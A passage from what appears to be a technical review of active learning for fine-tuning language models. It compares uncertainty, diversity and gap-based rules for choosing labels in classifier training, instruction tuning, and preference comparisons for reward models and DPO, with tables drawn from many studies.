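| 1.8B model trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

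Expert labels raised the larger model's agreement with the experts by more than half on both tasks. The gain closed 44% of the gap to the experts' agreement with one another on the easier task and 27% on the harder one. The smaller model's agreement barely changed. It needed only a few hundred labels to match its earlier score, but a kappa of 0.13 is close to chance.

A few hundred expert labels can therefore be more useful than 100,000 crowdsourced ones, but choosing confusable ads may not be the reason. The annotators' skill also differed, and the share of positive examples (ads the model is meant to catch) rose from about 5% to about 40%.

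The change in balance could account for a lot of the gain, because the test ads came from the same selected set and were also about 40% positive. A model trained on data with few positives tends to flag few ads. Suppose such a model catches 35% of the positives in the test set and wrongly flags 3% of the benign ads, which gives a kappa of 0.36. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold for flagging an ad until the model catches 70% of the positives would make it wrongly flag about 17% of the benign ads and raise its kappa to 0.53. This increase is most of the larger model's gain on the easier task, even though lowering the threshold doesn't make a model better at telling the two kinds of ad apart.

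Krause and Chang did not include models trained on expert labels for random ads. When fewer than 1% of ads are positive, as with clickbait, 400 random ads would contain about four positives at most, so the comparison would mainly confirm that a model needs positive examples. A better test would have experts label random ads from each of the two categories the model assigns, mixed so that about 40% are positive. Any remaining advantage for the confusable pairs would come from their position near the boundary.

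Krause and Chang also report that their expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when the experts' kappa with one another was above 0.8. With 40% positives, a kappa of 0.8 means two experts agree on about 90% of ads. If they make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The threshold can't be sharp, since the experts on the harder task reached only 0.78 and their labels still improved the larger model. But a kappa of 0.8 is hard to reach in a loop that sends people the most confusing cases.

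### Moderation loops and rare categories

Markov and colleagues compared their mixture of random, high-scoring and uncertain samples with random selection, using about 6,000 new labels in each run of OpenAI's moderation loop. The table gives approximate numbers of samples, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Category | Found by random selection | Found by the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89 | 1,530 |
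| Violence | 29 | 600 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 110 |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 2 | 40 |

After three rounds, the classifier trained on the mixture had improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues report up to a tenfold improvement for rare categories, using a measure that combines the share of undesired content the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It isn't surprising that 40 examples of threats worked better than two, which are hardly enough for a classifier to learn from.

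The uncertain samples probably helped raise these counts. If a classifier is well calibrated, about half of the samples it scores near 0.5 for self-harm contain it, compared with one in 1,100 random samples. Uncertainty sampling is therefore partly a way to find positives in a rare category, whether or not borderline positives teach the model more than obvious ones.

This advantage should shrink when positives are already common, as in the TikTok comments Hakimi and colleagues used. They collected crowdworkers' labels beforehand, then revealed them in ten rounds of 50, after a starting set of 30. They compared entropy, BALD, K-center and BADGE with random selection, using four small pretrained classifiers and ten repetitions. None of the four rules reliably beat random selection. About 22% of the comments in the human-labelled evaluation set were hostile, so a random batch of 50 from a similar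 pool would contain about 11 hostile ones.

Hostile comments were common because a language model had already cut the pool from 277,902 comments to 25,974 by removing those that weren't about immigration. A topic filter like this can provide some of the benefit of selection without any retraining, but it may permanently remove relevant cases. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the removed comments, and it found none about immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 was right every time, up to about 0.6% of the removed comments, or roughly 1,500, could still be relevant.

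In their annotation loop on gender-based violence, Zhang and colleagues ranked posts by entropy but sampled separately from each predicted label to keep one label from filling the batch.

### Other classifier loops

Chou and Chou (2025), in *LAUD*, ran a loop with one live annotator to find coffee and tea products among 100,000 product names, mostly in Chinese. They started a BERT classifier with 16 labels on names it was confident about. Then, in each of nine rounds, the annotator labeled the 16 names the classifier was least sure of. The labels in their comparison group, which they call random, went to names that the classifier had confidently marked as positive before any training, which is closer to the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

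To estimate precision, they checked 200 of the names that each model marked as positive. For coffee, 98.0% were correct with uncertainty sampling and 96.5% in the comparison group, a difference of three names. For tea, the figures were 95.0% and 83.0%. Precision ignores the products a model misses, but multiplying it by the number of names marked positive gives a rough count of how many the model found:

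| Model | Coffee products found | Tea products found |
|---|---|---|
| Confident positives, labelled by a person | 1,060 | 3,530 |
| Uncertain names, labelled by a person | 4,160 | 4,100 |
| Uncertain names, labelled by Gemini | 2,410 | 7,840 |

By this count, uncertainty sampling found four times as many coffee products but only 16% more tea products. The model trained on Gemini's labels found almost twice as many tea products as the one trained on a person's labels. If that estimate is right, the model trained on the person's labels missed nearly half of the tea products despite its 95% precision. The paper doesn't make clear whether a person or Gemini checked the last model's precision.

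Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, report needing up to 80% fewer labels than with random selection to train small text classifiers with a language model as the annotator. That figure is the best result across several datasets and five types of classifier. Their rule goes through the pool in random order and accepts each case with a probability equal to its uncertainty score, scaled from 0 to 1. It accepts a case with a score of 0.8 four times in five and one with a score of 0.05 one time in 20, so some low-uncertainty cases still get labels. The rule can also save computation because it scores only enough cases to fill a batch. If the average score is 0.2, a batch of 500 requires scoring about 2,500 cases, however large the pool is.

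Some reported savings are measured against a baseline other than random selection. In *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025) report cutting annotation by up to 30% compared with training on a full existing dataset. They also chose the best of many combinations of methods for each language. When they changed one component at a time on Turkish, the F1 score rose from 91.06 to only 91.15 with BALD and 91.14 with an epinet, but to 91.85 with repeated clustering.

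### Dividing a label budget among tasks

Arabelly and colleagues tested selection for written answers on Llama-2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023. Their main pool was a set of 90,000 prompts from FLAN V2, with the existing answers as the simulated annotator. The prompts belong to 1,691 tasks, such as translation, algebra and summarisation. Their own rule uses uncertainty to decide how many labels each task gets, then picks cases within the task at random. The number of labels for task t is:

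αₜ = C ÷ confₜ, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of the number of prompts in the task

Here confₜ is the model's average sequence probability on the task, and C is the number that makes the allocations add up to the budget. A task with fewer than five prompts has all of them labelled. Suppose there are 100 labels for three tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Average confidence | Share by confidence alone | Final allocation |
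|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Summarisation | 1,000 | 0.05 | 27.8 | 35 |
| Open questions | 60 | 0.02 | 69.4 | 60 |

The inverse confidences are 2, 20 and 50. Dividing the 100 labels in those proportions gives the fourth column. But classification must have at least 5 labels, and open questions has only 60 prompts. Giving them 5 and 60 labels leaves 35 for summarisation, so C is 35 × 0.05 = 1.75. With this C, classification would get 3.5 labels, which is raised to the minimum of 5, and open questions would get 87.5, which is cut to the maximum of 60.

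Arabelly and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks that require written answers. In the table, "equal split" means giving every task about the same number of labels, and "least confident tasks" means labeling every case in the tasks with the lowest average confidence.

| Selection rule | MMLU: 20,000 labels | MMLU: 30,000 | MMLU: 45,000 | BBH: 20,000 | BBH: 30,000 | BBH: 45,000 |
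|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.67 | 46.28 | 47.85 | 38.42 | 39.99 | 38.14 |
| Mean entropy | 43.79 | 45.49 | 46.82 | 38.45 | 38.27 | 40.14 |
| Least confidence | 45.24 | 45.70 | 47.20 | 39.50 | 38.68 | 39.55 |
| Minimum margin | 46.09 | 46.51 | 47.65 | 40.44 | 40.42 | 38.68 |
| Equal split | 45.83 | 46.25 | 48.63 | 39.02 | 39.63 | 41.10 |
| Least confident tasks | 47.50 | 47.56 | 47.66 | 39.52 | 39.88 | 40.78 |
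| Confidence-weighted split | 47.88 | 48.34 | 48.46 | 39.96 | 41.04 | 40.86 |

Training on all 90,000 answers gave 48.94 on MMLU and 40.02 on BBH. On MMLU, the confidence-weighted split did as well with 20,000 labels as random selection with 45,000. Choosing individual cases by mean entropy or least confidence did worse than random selection at every budget. Uncertainty therefore helped in choosing tasks but not individual cases. One likely reason is that averaging confidence over a task smooths out the noise in individual scores, while random selection within the task avoids filling the batch with outliers and near-copies.

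The rule may reduce the number of labels more than it reduces the work, because it favours tasks with long answers. If the answers it selects take 2.25 times as long to write as random ones, writing 20,000 of them takes as long as writing 45,000 random ones. Length isn't the only influence on its choices, though, since many labels went to algebra, where answers are often short.

The BBH results are too erratic to rank the selection rules. The random baseline's score fell by almost two points between 30,000 and 45,000 labels, and training on all 90,000 scored only 1.6 points higher than the baseline did with 20,000. Determinantal selection did best at the smallest budget, the confidence-weighted split at the middle one, and facility location at the largest.

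On Dolly, a set of 13,500 prompts with human-written answers, the confidence-weighted split scored 39.74 on MMLU with 3,000 labels, compared with 33.33 for random selection and 35.33 for the full dataset. Its score fell to 38.93 with 6,000 labels. Bhatt and colleagues measured 37.58 for the same model before fine-tuning. If the two test set-ups are comparable, training on all of Dolly made the model worse at MMLU, and some of the benefit of selection came from leaving out examples that hurt performance. BBH scores with random selection also fell as Dolly labels were added, from 36.43 with 3,000 labels to 34.02 with the full dataset.

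Arabelly and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers to 805 prompts. It rated the model trained on 20,000 selected FLAN labels above the one trained on all 90,000 in 54.3% of comparisons. It rated the model trained on 3,000 selected Dolly labels above the one trained on the full dataset in 52.3%, which could be due to chance with 805 prompts.

### How well the results repeat

Bhatt and colleagues had earlier run much the same experiment with the same model and about 99,000 FLAN prompts, again using existing answers. The table shows how far each rule's MMLU score was above or below the score for random selection in each study.

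| Selection rule | Bhatt: 20,000 labels | Bhatt: 30,000 | Bhatt: 45,000 | Arabelly: 20,000 | Arabelly: 30,000 | Arabelly: 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Least confidence | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Mean margin | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Minimum margin | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
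| Facility location | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

Bhatt and colleagues concluded that facility location could halve the number of labels needed, because 45,000 labels chosen that way did about as well as 90,000. Most of that advantage disappeared in the later study. The two studies' random baselines for 45,000 labels also differ, at 45.99 and 47.85, a gap larger than nearly every selection effect in the table. Small differences in training or in the pool seem to matter about as much as the selection rule. The confidence-weighted split has the best MMLU results of these methods, but those results also need to be repeated in another study.

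Neither study supports choosing individual cases by uncertainty alone. Bhatt and colleagues think such rules often select redundant examples. At 45,000 labels, the uncertainty rule minimum margin scored 45.31 on MMLU. Combining it with facility location, which adds variety, raised the score to 46.26, but facility location alone scored 47.63. The ranking also depends on the test, since margin-based rules did clearly better than random selection when GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

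### Selection with LoRA

Both studies used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that takes much less memory than updating every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

ΔW = α × B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the size of the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have about 66,000.

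Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *STAR* that LoRA can remove the benefit of uncertainty sampling. They simulated an annotation loop on Llama-2 7B, using three existing datasets in place of human annotators. Uncertainty sampling beat random selection when every weight was trainable, but did worse in five of six comparisons with LoRA. The table gives the results for sampling by entropy, scored by the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average accuracy as labels accumulate.

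| Dataset | Random | Entropy | Entropy with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 27.37 | 27.16 | 28.83 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 60.46 | 60.65 | 61.91 |
| OpenBookQA: multiple-choice science | 63.44 | 63.36 | 66.17 |

Selecting cases by plain entropy worked about as well as selecting them at random. The largest shortfall, two points on BoolQ, came from a second score that uses the correct answer to calculate uncertainty. An annotation loop couldn't use that score because the correct answer isn't known until someone annotates the case.

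Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is overconfidence, since the LoRA model's wrong answers on BoolQ often had a confidence of around 70%. The second is that the untrained model and the LoRA model are uncertain about different cases. Among the 1,000 cases with the highest entropy at the start, the two models' scores had almost no correlation. Looking only at high-entropy cases makes the correlation appear weaker than it would be across the pool. But if the models do differ this much, selecting a single batch before training, as Bhatt and Arabelly did, is a problem.

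Their correction mixes the uncertainty of the two models:

u = λ × u(base model) + (1 − λ) × u(LoRA model)

The base model's weight, λ, shrinks with each round as the LoRA model's scores become more reliable. If the base model's uncertainty is 0.9 and the LoRA model's is 0.2, the combined score is 0.76 when λ is 0.8 and 0.34 when λ is 0.2. With this weighting alone, selecting by entropy beat random selection on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The full method also limits overconfidence by shrinking the weights in B and averaging the scores over several passes, each with random parts of A switched off.

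### Summaries, paraphrases and short answers

In *Active Learning for Natural Language Generation*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2023) report the broadest test on written answers. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions, on nine existing datasets for paraphrasing, summarisation, writing questions and changing the formality of a text. They compared four selection rules with random selection at 18 budgets of up to 1,000 labels, and repeated each run five times.

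No rule beat random selection consistently. For paraphrasing and formality, none had a clear benefit on any dataset, and the results for summaries and questions were mixed. One uncertainty rule, which measures how much the model's answers vary when random parts of the network are switched off, helped on no more than one of the nine datasets. Most of the improvement from training came in the first few rounds, sometimes from the first 20 labels, so there was little left for a selection rule to improve after that.

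*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs* (2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about existing uncertainty rules for tasks with several correct answers, although its own method did better on questions about pictures. *DUAL* (2025), which combines uncertainty and variety for summarisation, also says that random selection often beats earlier methods.

More recent results with hybrid rules are better. In *ATGen*, Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) tested several rules on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, using labels from existing datasets. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the three best rules needed answers to 4% of the dataset to reach an accuracy for which random selection needed 12%. They also beat random selection on school mathematics, reading comprehension and email summaries.

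None of the three relies on token uncertainty alone. HUDS divides cases into bands by uncertainty, then combines each case's uncertainty with its distance from the centre of its band. HADAS selects texts on which the model tends to invent or distort facts. Facility location uses no uncertainty score. Tsvigun and colleagues also tested a length-corrected sequence probability, but did not find it consistently better than random selection.

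Tsvigun and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 writing the answers. The best selection rules still outperformed the others, but accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by several percentage points for every rule, which they attribute to DeepSeek-R1's mistakes.

These experiments on written answers used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's much larger models. A stronger model can already do more of these tasks before fine-tuning, which could leave even less for selection to improve.

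### Why written answers are harder to select

Perlitz and colleagues point out that a model dividing its probability between two paraphrases may be right about both, whereas a classifier is likely to be wrong when two labels seem equally probable. Suppose a prompt has eight equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/8. The entropy is 3 bits, so a rule that selects high-entropy prompts will favour this one. If the annotator then writes one of the eight answers, the model learns nothing useful, and heavy training on that answer could make it less likely to give the other seven.

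If eight models in an ensemble are each certain of a different answer to a factual question with one correct answer, the entropy of their average prediction is also 3 bits, but here one label shows which model is right. BALD gives this question a score of 3 bits, and it gives the paraphrasing prompt a score of 0 if all the models make the same prediction for the paraphrase. For written answers, a selection rule needs to measure disagreement about content, and scores based on single tokens do this poorly.

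Active learning has often worked for machine translation, where most sentences have many good translations, so the existence of several correct answers can't be the whole explanation. Perlitz and colleagues note that this work concentrates on languages with little training data. When a model doesn't know the words of a language, its uncertainty comes mostly from that gap, so it may be a better guide to which cases to annotate than it is for English summaries.

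Another difference is that a selection rule for a classifier can correct a shortage of examples in a rare category. In OpenAI's loop, it increased the number of examples of a threat from two to 40. Sets of prompts for written answers often have no such shortage. When they do, it is usually a shortage of whole tasks, which may be why dividing labels among tasks worked better for Arabelly and colleagues than ranking individual prompts.

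The tests also differ in how closely they match the training data. A moderation classifier is trained and tested on the same kind of content, so fixing its errors in the pool should improve its score. MMLU is a less direct test of training on FLAN answers, because the model may learn to follow instructions and format an answer, which it can do from many different prompts. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiment, the first 20,000 randomly selected labels provided about two-thirds of the improvement that 90,000 did. A developer who wants selection to help with written answers should therefore test on held-out prompts from the task the model will perform.

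## Fine-tuning on people's comparisons between answers

When annotators compare answers, the selection rule has to choose both a prompt and the two answers to show. The choice of answers matters because 16 answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs. Comparisons are also slow to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

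The amount of labeling work that selection can save seems to depend on how the comparisons are used. In some experiments, choosing pairs by uncertainty greatly reduced the number of labels needed to train a reward model. But language models trained directly on such pairs with DPO have often done no better than models trained on random pairs, and sometimes worse.

### From comparisons to rewards

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

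P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) ÷ [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))]

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance of winning is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices annotators made.

DPO uses the same formula but calculates an *implicit reward* from the language model's own probabilities:

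implicit reward of A = β × ln[π(A) ÷ π₀(A)]

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and β is a constant. The two models are identical when training starts, so every implicit reward is 0 and every predicted comparison is 50–50. At that point, a selection rule that uses implicit rewards can't rank any pair above another.

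### Three rules that pick different pairs

Most selection rules for comparisons are versions of three ideas:

- *Largest disagreement* takes the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across an ensemble of reward models. Several papers call this rule infomax.
- *Near-tie* takes the pair with the smallest difference in average reward. This is uncertainty sampling applied to comparisons.
- *Largest plausible gap* takes the pair in which one answer might beat the other most decisively.

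*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeltaUCB, a version of the largest-gap rule. DeltaUCB gives each answer a range of plausible rewards, the ensemble's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For each pair, it puts the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's into the Bradley–Terry formula, then selects the pair with the highest result.

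Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of inflation for a child. Answers A and B are ordinary explanations, and C is a story about a sweet shop. An ensemble of two reward models agrees about A and B but not about the story:

| Answer | Reward from model 1 | Reward from model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

The next table applies the three rules, using one standard deviation for the plausible range. The probabilities are for the first answer in each pair.

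| Pair | Model 1's prediction | Model 2's prediction | Variance of predictions | Gap in average reward | Highest plausible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.96 |

The near-tie rule picks A and B, the largest-disagreement rule picks B and C, and the largest-plausible-gap rule picks A and C. As with BALD, the pair the models disagree on most is the best test of which model is right.

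*Double Thompson sampling* aims instead to find the best answer. It draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the answer that member ranks first, then draws again until it gets a different answer. Here it would compare C, which model 1 ranks first, with A, which model 2 ranks first. It would leave out B, which neither model ranks first.

### The case for near-ties

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's Fisher information about the reward gap between two answers is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time, so a label on a near-tie gives about five times as much information about the size of the gap as a label on such a one-sided pair.

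Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a theory on a similar intuition. Their aim is to identify the better answer in every pair. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the reward gap. If the whole interval is above zero, the winner is already known, and further labels on that pair are wasted even if the interval is wide. Their simpler rule takes the pair with the highest score:

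score = half the width of the confidence interval − the size of the estimated gap

The score is positive only when the interval includes zero. With one standard deviation as the half-width, B and C in the example score 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7, A and C score 0.2, and A and B score −0.5, so the rule picks B and C. The rule favours near-ties only when it is uncertain which answer is better, and the ensemble already predicts with high confidence that A is slightly better than B.

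This can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule based only on the width of the intervals keeps labelling all 100 pairs until the hardest one is settled. By Zhao and Jun's result, it needs labels in proportion to 100 ÷ 0.1² = 10,000. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs labels in proportion to 100 + 1 ÷ 0.1² = 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

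Zhao and Jun tested the rule on existing human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They trained a simple reward head on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding 50 labels per round, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Plain near-tie selection was less accurate at first but eventually came close. When the reward heads were used to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts, the results also favoured their rule, although some confidence intervals were consistent with no difference.

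The theory's weakness is that its goal counts a wrong winner as equally serious in every pair, even though a user loses little by getting the worse of two nearly equal answers. The closest pairs also take the most labels to settle. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a reward model that is better by this measure improves the language model trained on it.

### Early tests of ensemble disagreement

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used largest disagreement to select comparisons for training simulated robots and Atari players. The method sampled many pairs of short clips of behaviour and asked people to compare the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. Gleave and Irving report that this saved labels in around three-quarters of the tasks. But Christiano and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method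 to measure their effect, and found that selecting pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks. They called the rule "a crude approximation" to choosing the most valuable comparison.

*LEMUR* (2026), a more recent study of control tasks, also found that choosing the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates as needed brought only a modest gain. Random pairs achieved most of the same performance, and the length of the clips mattered much more than which clips were compared.

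Gleave and Irving then tested selection on language, using about 93,000 existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one 417-million-parameter language model. At each step, they used a selection rule to choose one comparison from 16 random candidates and revealed its label, until the ensemble had 4,096 labels. They tried choosing near-ties, choosing the comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most, and a form of Thompson sampling, with five training runs each. None of these rules did significantly better than random selection.

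To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the comparisons and used its predictions as the true probabilities, so that they could measure how wrong each ensemble was on each pair. The correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was only 0.25 with three members, and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

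There was also little room for improvement, since a single model of this size agreed with the annotators only about 62% of the time even after training on all 93,000 comparisons. The rules could also choose only among existing pairs of summaries, which might not have included the most informative ones.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) selected from a larger pool of answer pairs. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, which make 4,950 possible pairs. An ensemble of ten small reward heads on Nano's frozen features chose one pair. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, simulated the annotator. Its choices were noisy, and on average it had only a 62% chance of giving the same pair the same label twice.

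To test each reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to pick the best of 100 new answers from Nano, then measured how often the simulated annotator preferred that answer to an ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. Largest disagreement did very well at first but later fell far behind. One likely reason is that it kept using labels on answers that earlier comparisons had shown to be poor, whereas double Thompson sampling concentrated on answers that might be the best. The test also favoured double Thompson sampling because the reward model only had to pick the best answer, not rank the rest correctly.

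This experiment didn't train the language model. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), by Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, applied selection to DPO, which trains the model. Their method scores prompts by the entropy of the model's answers, and pairs of answers by how certain the outcome of the comparison is, given the implicit rewards. Google DeepMind researchers later reviewed this line of work and put the reported savings at two to five times.

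### A tenfold saving, only partly from selection

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments, which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks. The annotator was simulated by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of answers, it calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that one would be preferred to the other, then drew a choice at random with that probability.

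Their best method is *online*, meaning that the language model keeps learning while the labels come in. After every 64 comparisons, it updates both the reward model and the language model, and the updated language model writes the next answers. For each new prompt:

1. The current language model writes 16 answers.
2. A hundred small heads on the reward model predict the outcome of each of the 120 possible pairs.
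3. The pair whose predictions vary most goes to the annotator.

This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a conventional *offline* method that used 200,000. The offline method collects all its comparisons on answers from the original language model, then trains a reward model, and then trains the language model. Performance was measured by how often the simulated annotator preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

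Much of that saving could come from online training. To separate its effect from that of selection, Asghari and colleagues ran another online method that also writes 16 answers per prompt but picks two at random. This method includes their correction for a problem that made earlier online methods get abruptly worse during training. Selection gave a higher win rate than random pairs, but the paper shows the difference only as a curve and doesn't give the number of labels saved. If the version with random pairs had needed 40,000 labels to reach the same level, for example, online training would account for a fivefold saving and selection for a twofold one. The paper's projected thousandfold gain with a million labels also combines the two effects.

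Selection may help because two random answers from one model are often rewordings of each other, and comparing them is largely wasted effort. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

The method trains the language model on the labelled pair and also on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards from the same 16. It adds pairs chosen this way from a further batch of prompts that the annotator doesn't label. The language model therefore learns largely from pairs that the reward model scores very differently, even though the annotator sees the uncertain ones.

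### Large gaps work better for DPO

DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. To test how this affects the selection of pairs, Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing a pair of answers, using the same 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families each answered every prompt. A large language model simulated the annotator, scoring answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average score was labelled as preferred.

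Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended prompts. The reward model column is for RewardBench 2. They treat differences under 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

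| How the pair is chosen | Answers scored per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Largest disagreement (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best answer and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Likely best and likely worst answer (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
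| Actual best and worst answer | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Large Qwen model's answer over small one's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The largest-disagreement rule did clearly worse than random selection for DPO and about as well for reward models. The two new rules that select for large gaps, DeltaUCB and DRTS, beat random selection on both. DRTS works like double Thompson sampling, except that it pairs the top-ranked answer from one draw with the bottom-ranked answer from another. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, both rules gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from the open-ended prompts, but it also did better on the other three benchmarks.

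The arithmetic of DPO helps explain this. When training starts, the model's predicted odds are 50–50 for every comparison, so each label pushes the model towards the winner with the same strength, 0.5 in units of β. If annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, the labels for A and B mostly cancel out, leaving an average push towards A of 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05. If they prefer A 95% of the time, the average push is 0.45, nine times as strong. Annotators who flip labels by mistake weaken the push further. The language model judge may be more consistent than people, but its choice between two nearly equal answers can depend on trivial differences in scores.

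Double Thompson sampling had worked well for Dwaracherla and colleagues but failed here. Melikidze and colleagues found that it identified strong answers, as intended, but then often compared two of them. Such comparisons help a reward model that has to pick the best of 100 answers, but they give DPO little to learn from because the rejected answer is almost as good as the preferred one.

The method in the last row of the table uses no labels. It assumes that Qwen3 32B's answer is better than that of Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model. This gave the best average DPO result, so developers may be able to get useful large-gap pairs for common tasks without annotators. But the method did badly for reward models, and much less well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DeltaUCB and DRTS remained among the best rules with both alternatives. Random pairs also did well with both, but only with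 a lot of data.

### Prompts whose answers vary in quality

Large gaps are possible only for prompts that produce both good and bad answers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use this to choose prompts in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model predicts, for every pair, the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The *preference variance* is the variance of those predictions. It is 0 if all the answers are equally good and can't exceed 0.25.

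Preference variance measures how much one reward model's predictions differ across pairs of answers, whereas ensemble disagreement measures how much several reward models differ about one pair. A prompt can have high preference variance even when the reward model is certain which answers are better.

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how much a prompt can change the model in DPO:

size of the update ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

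C depends on the model and the length of its answers. Cutting the variance to an eighth halves the limit. The model therefore can't learn much from prompts with very low variance, but high variance doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything useful.

In their main test, a reward model both measured the variance and supplied the labels. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half and the half with the lowest variance. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%, respectively. With UltraFeedback prompts, they were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%.

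Guo and colleagues also trained on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's original labels. The result was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They did not test a random 10%, so some of the benefit could have come from training on less data. They also call the labels human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data scored by a model.

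### Random selection in online DPO

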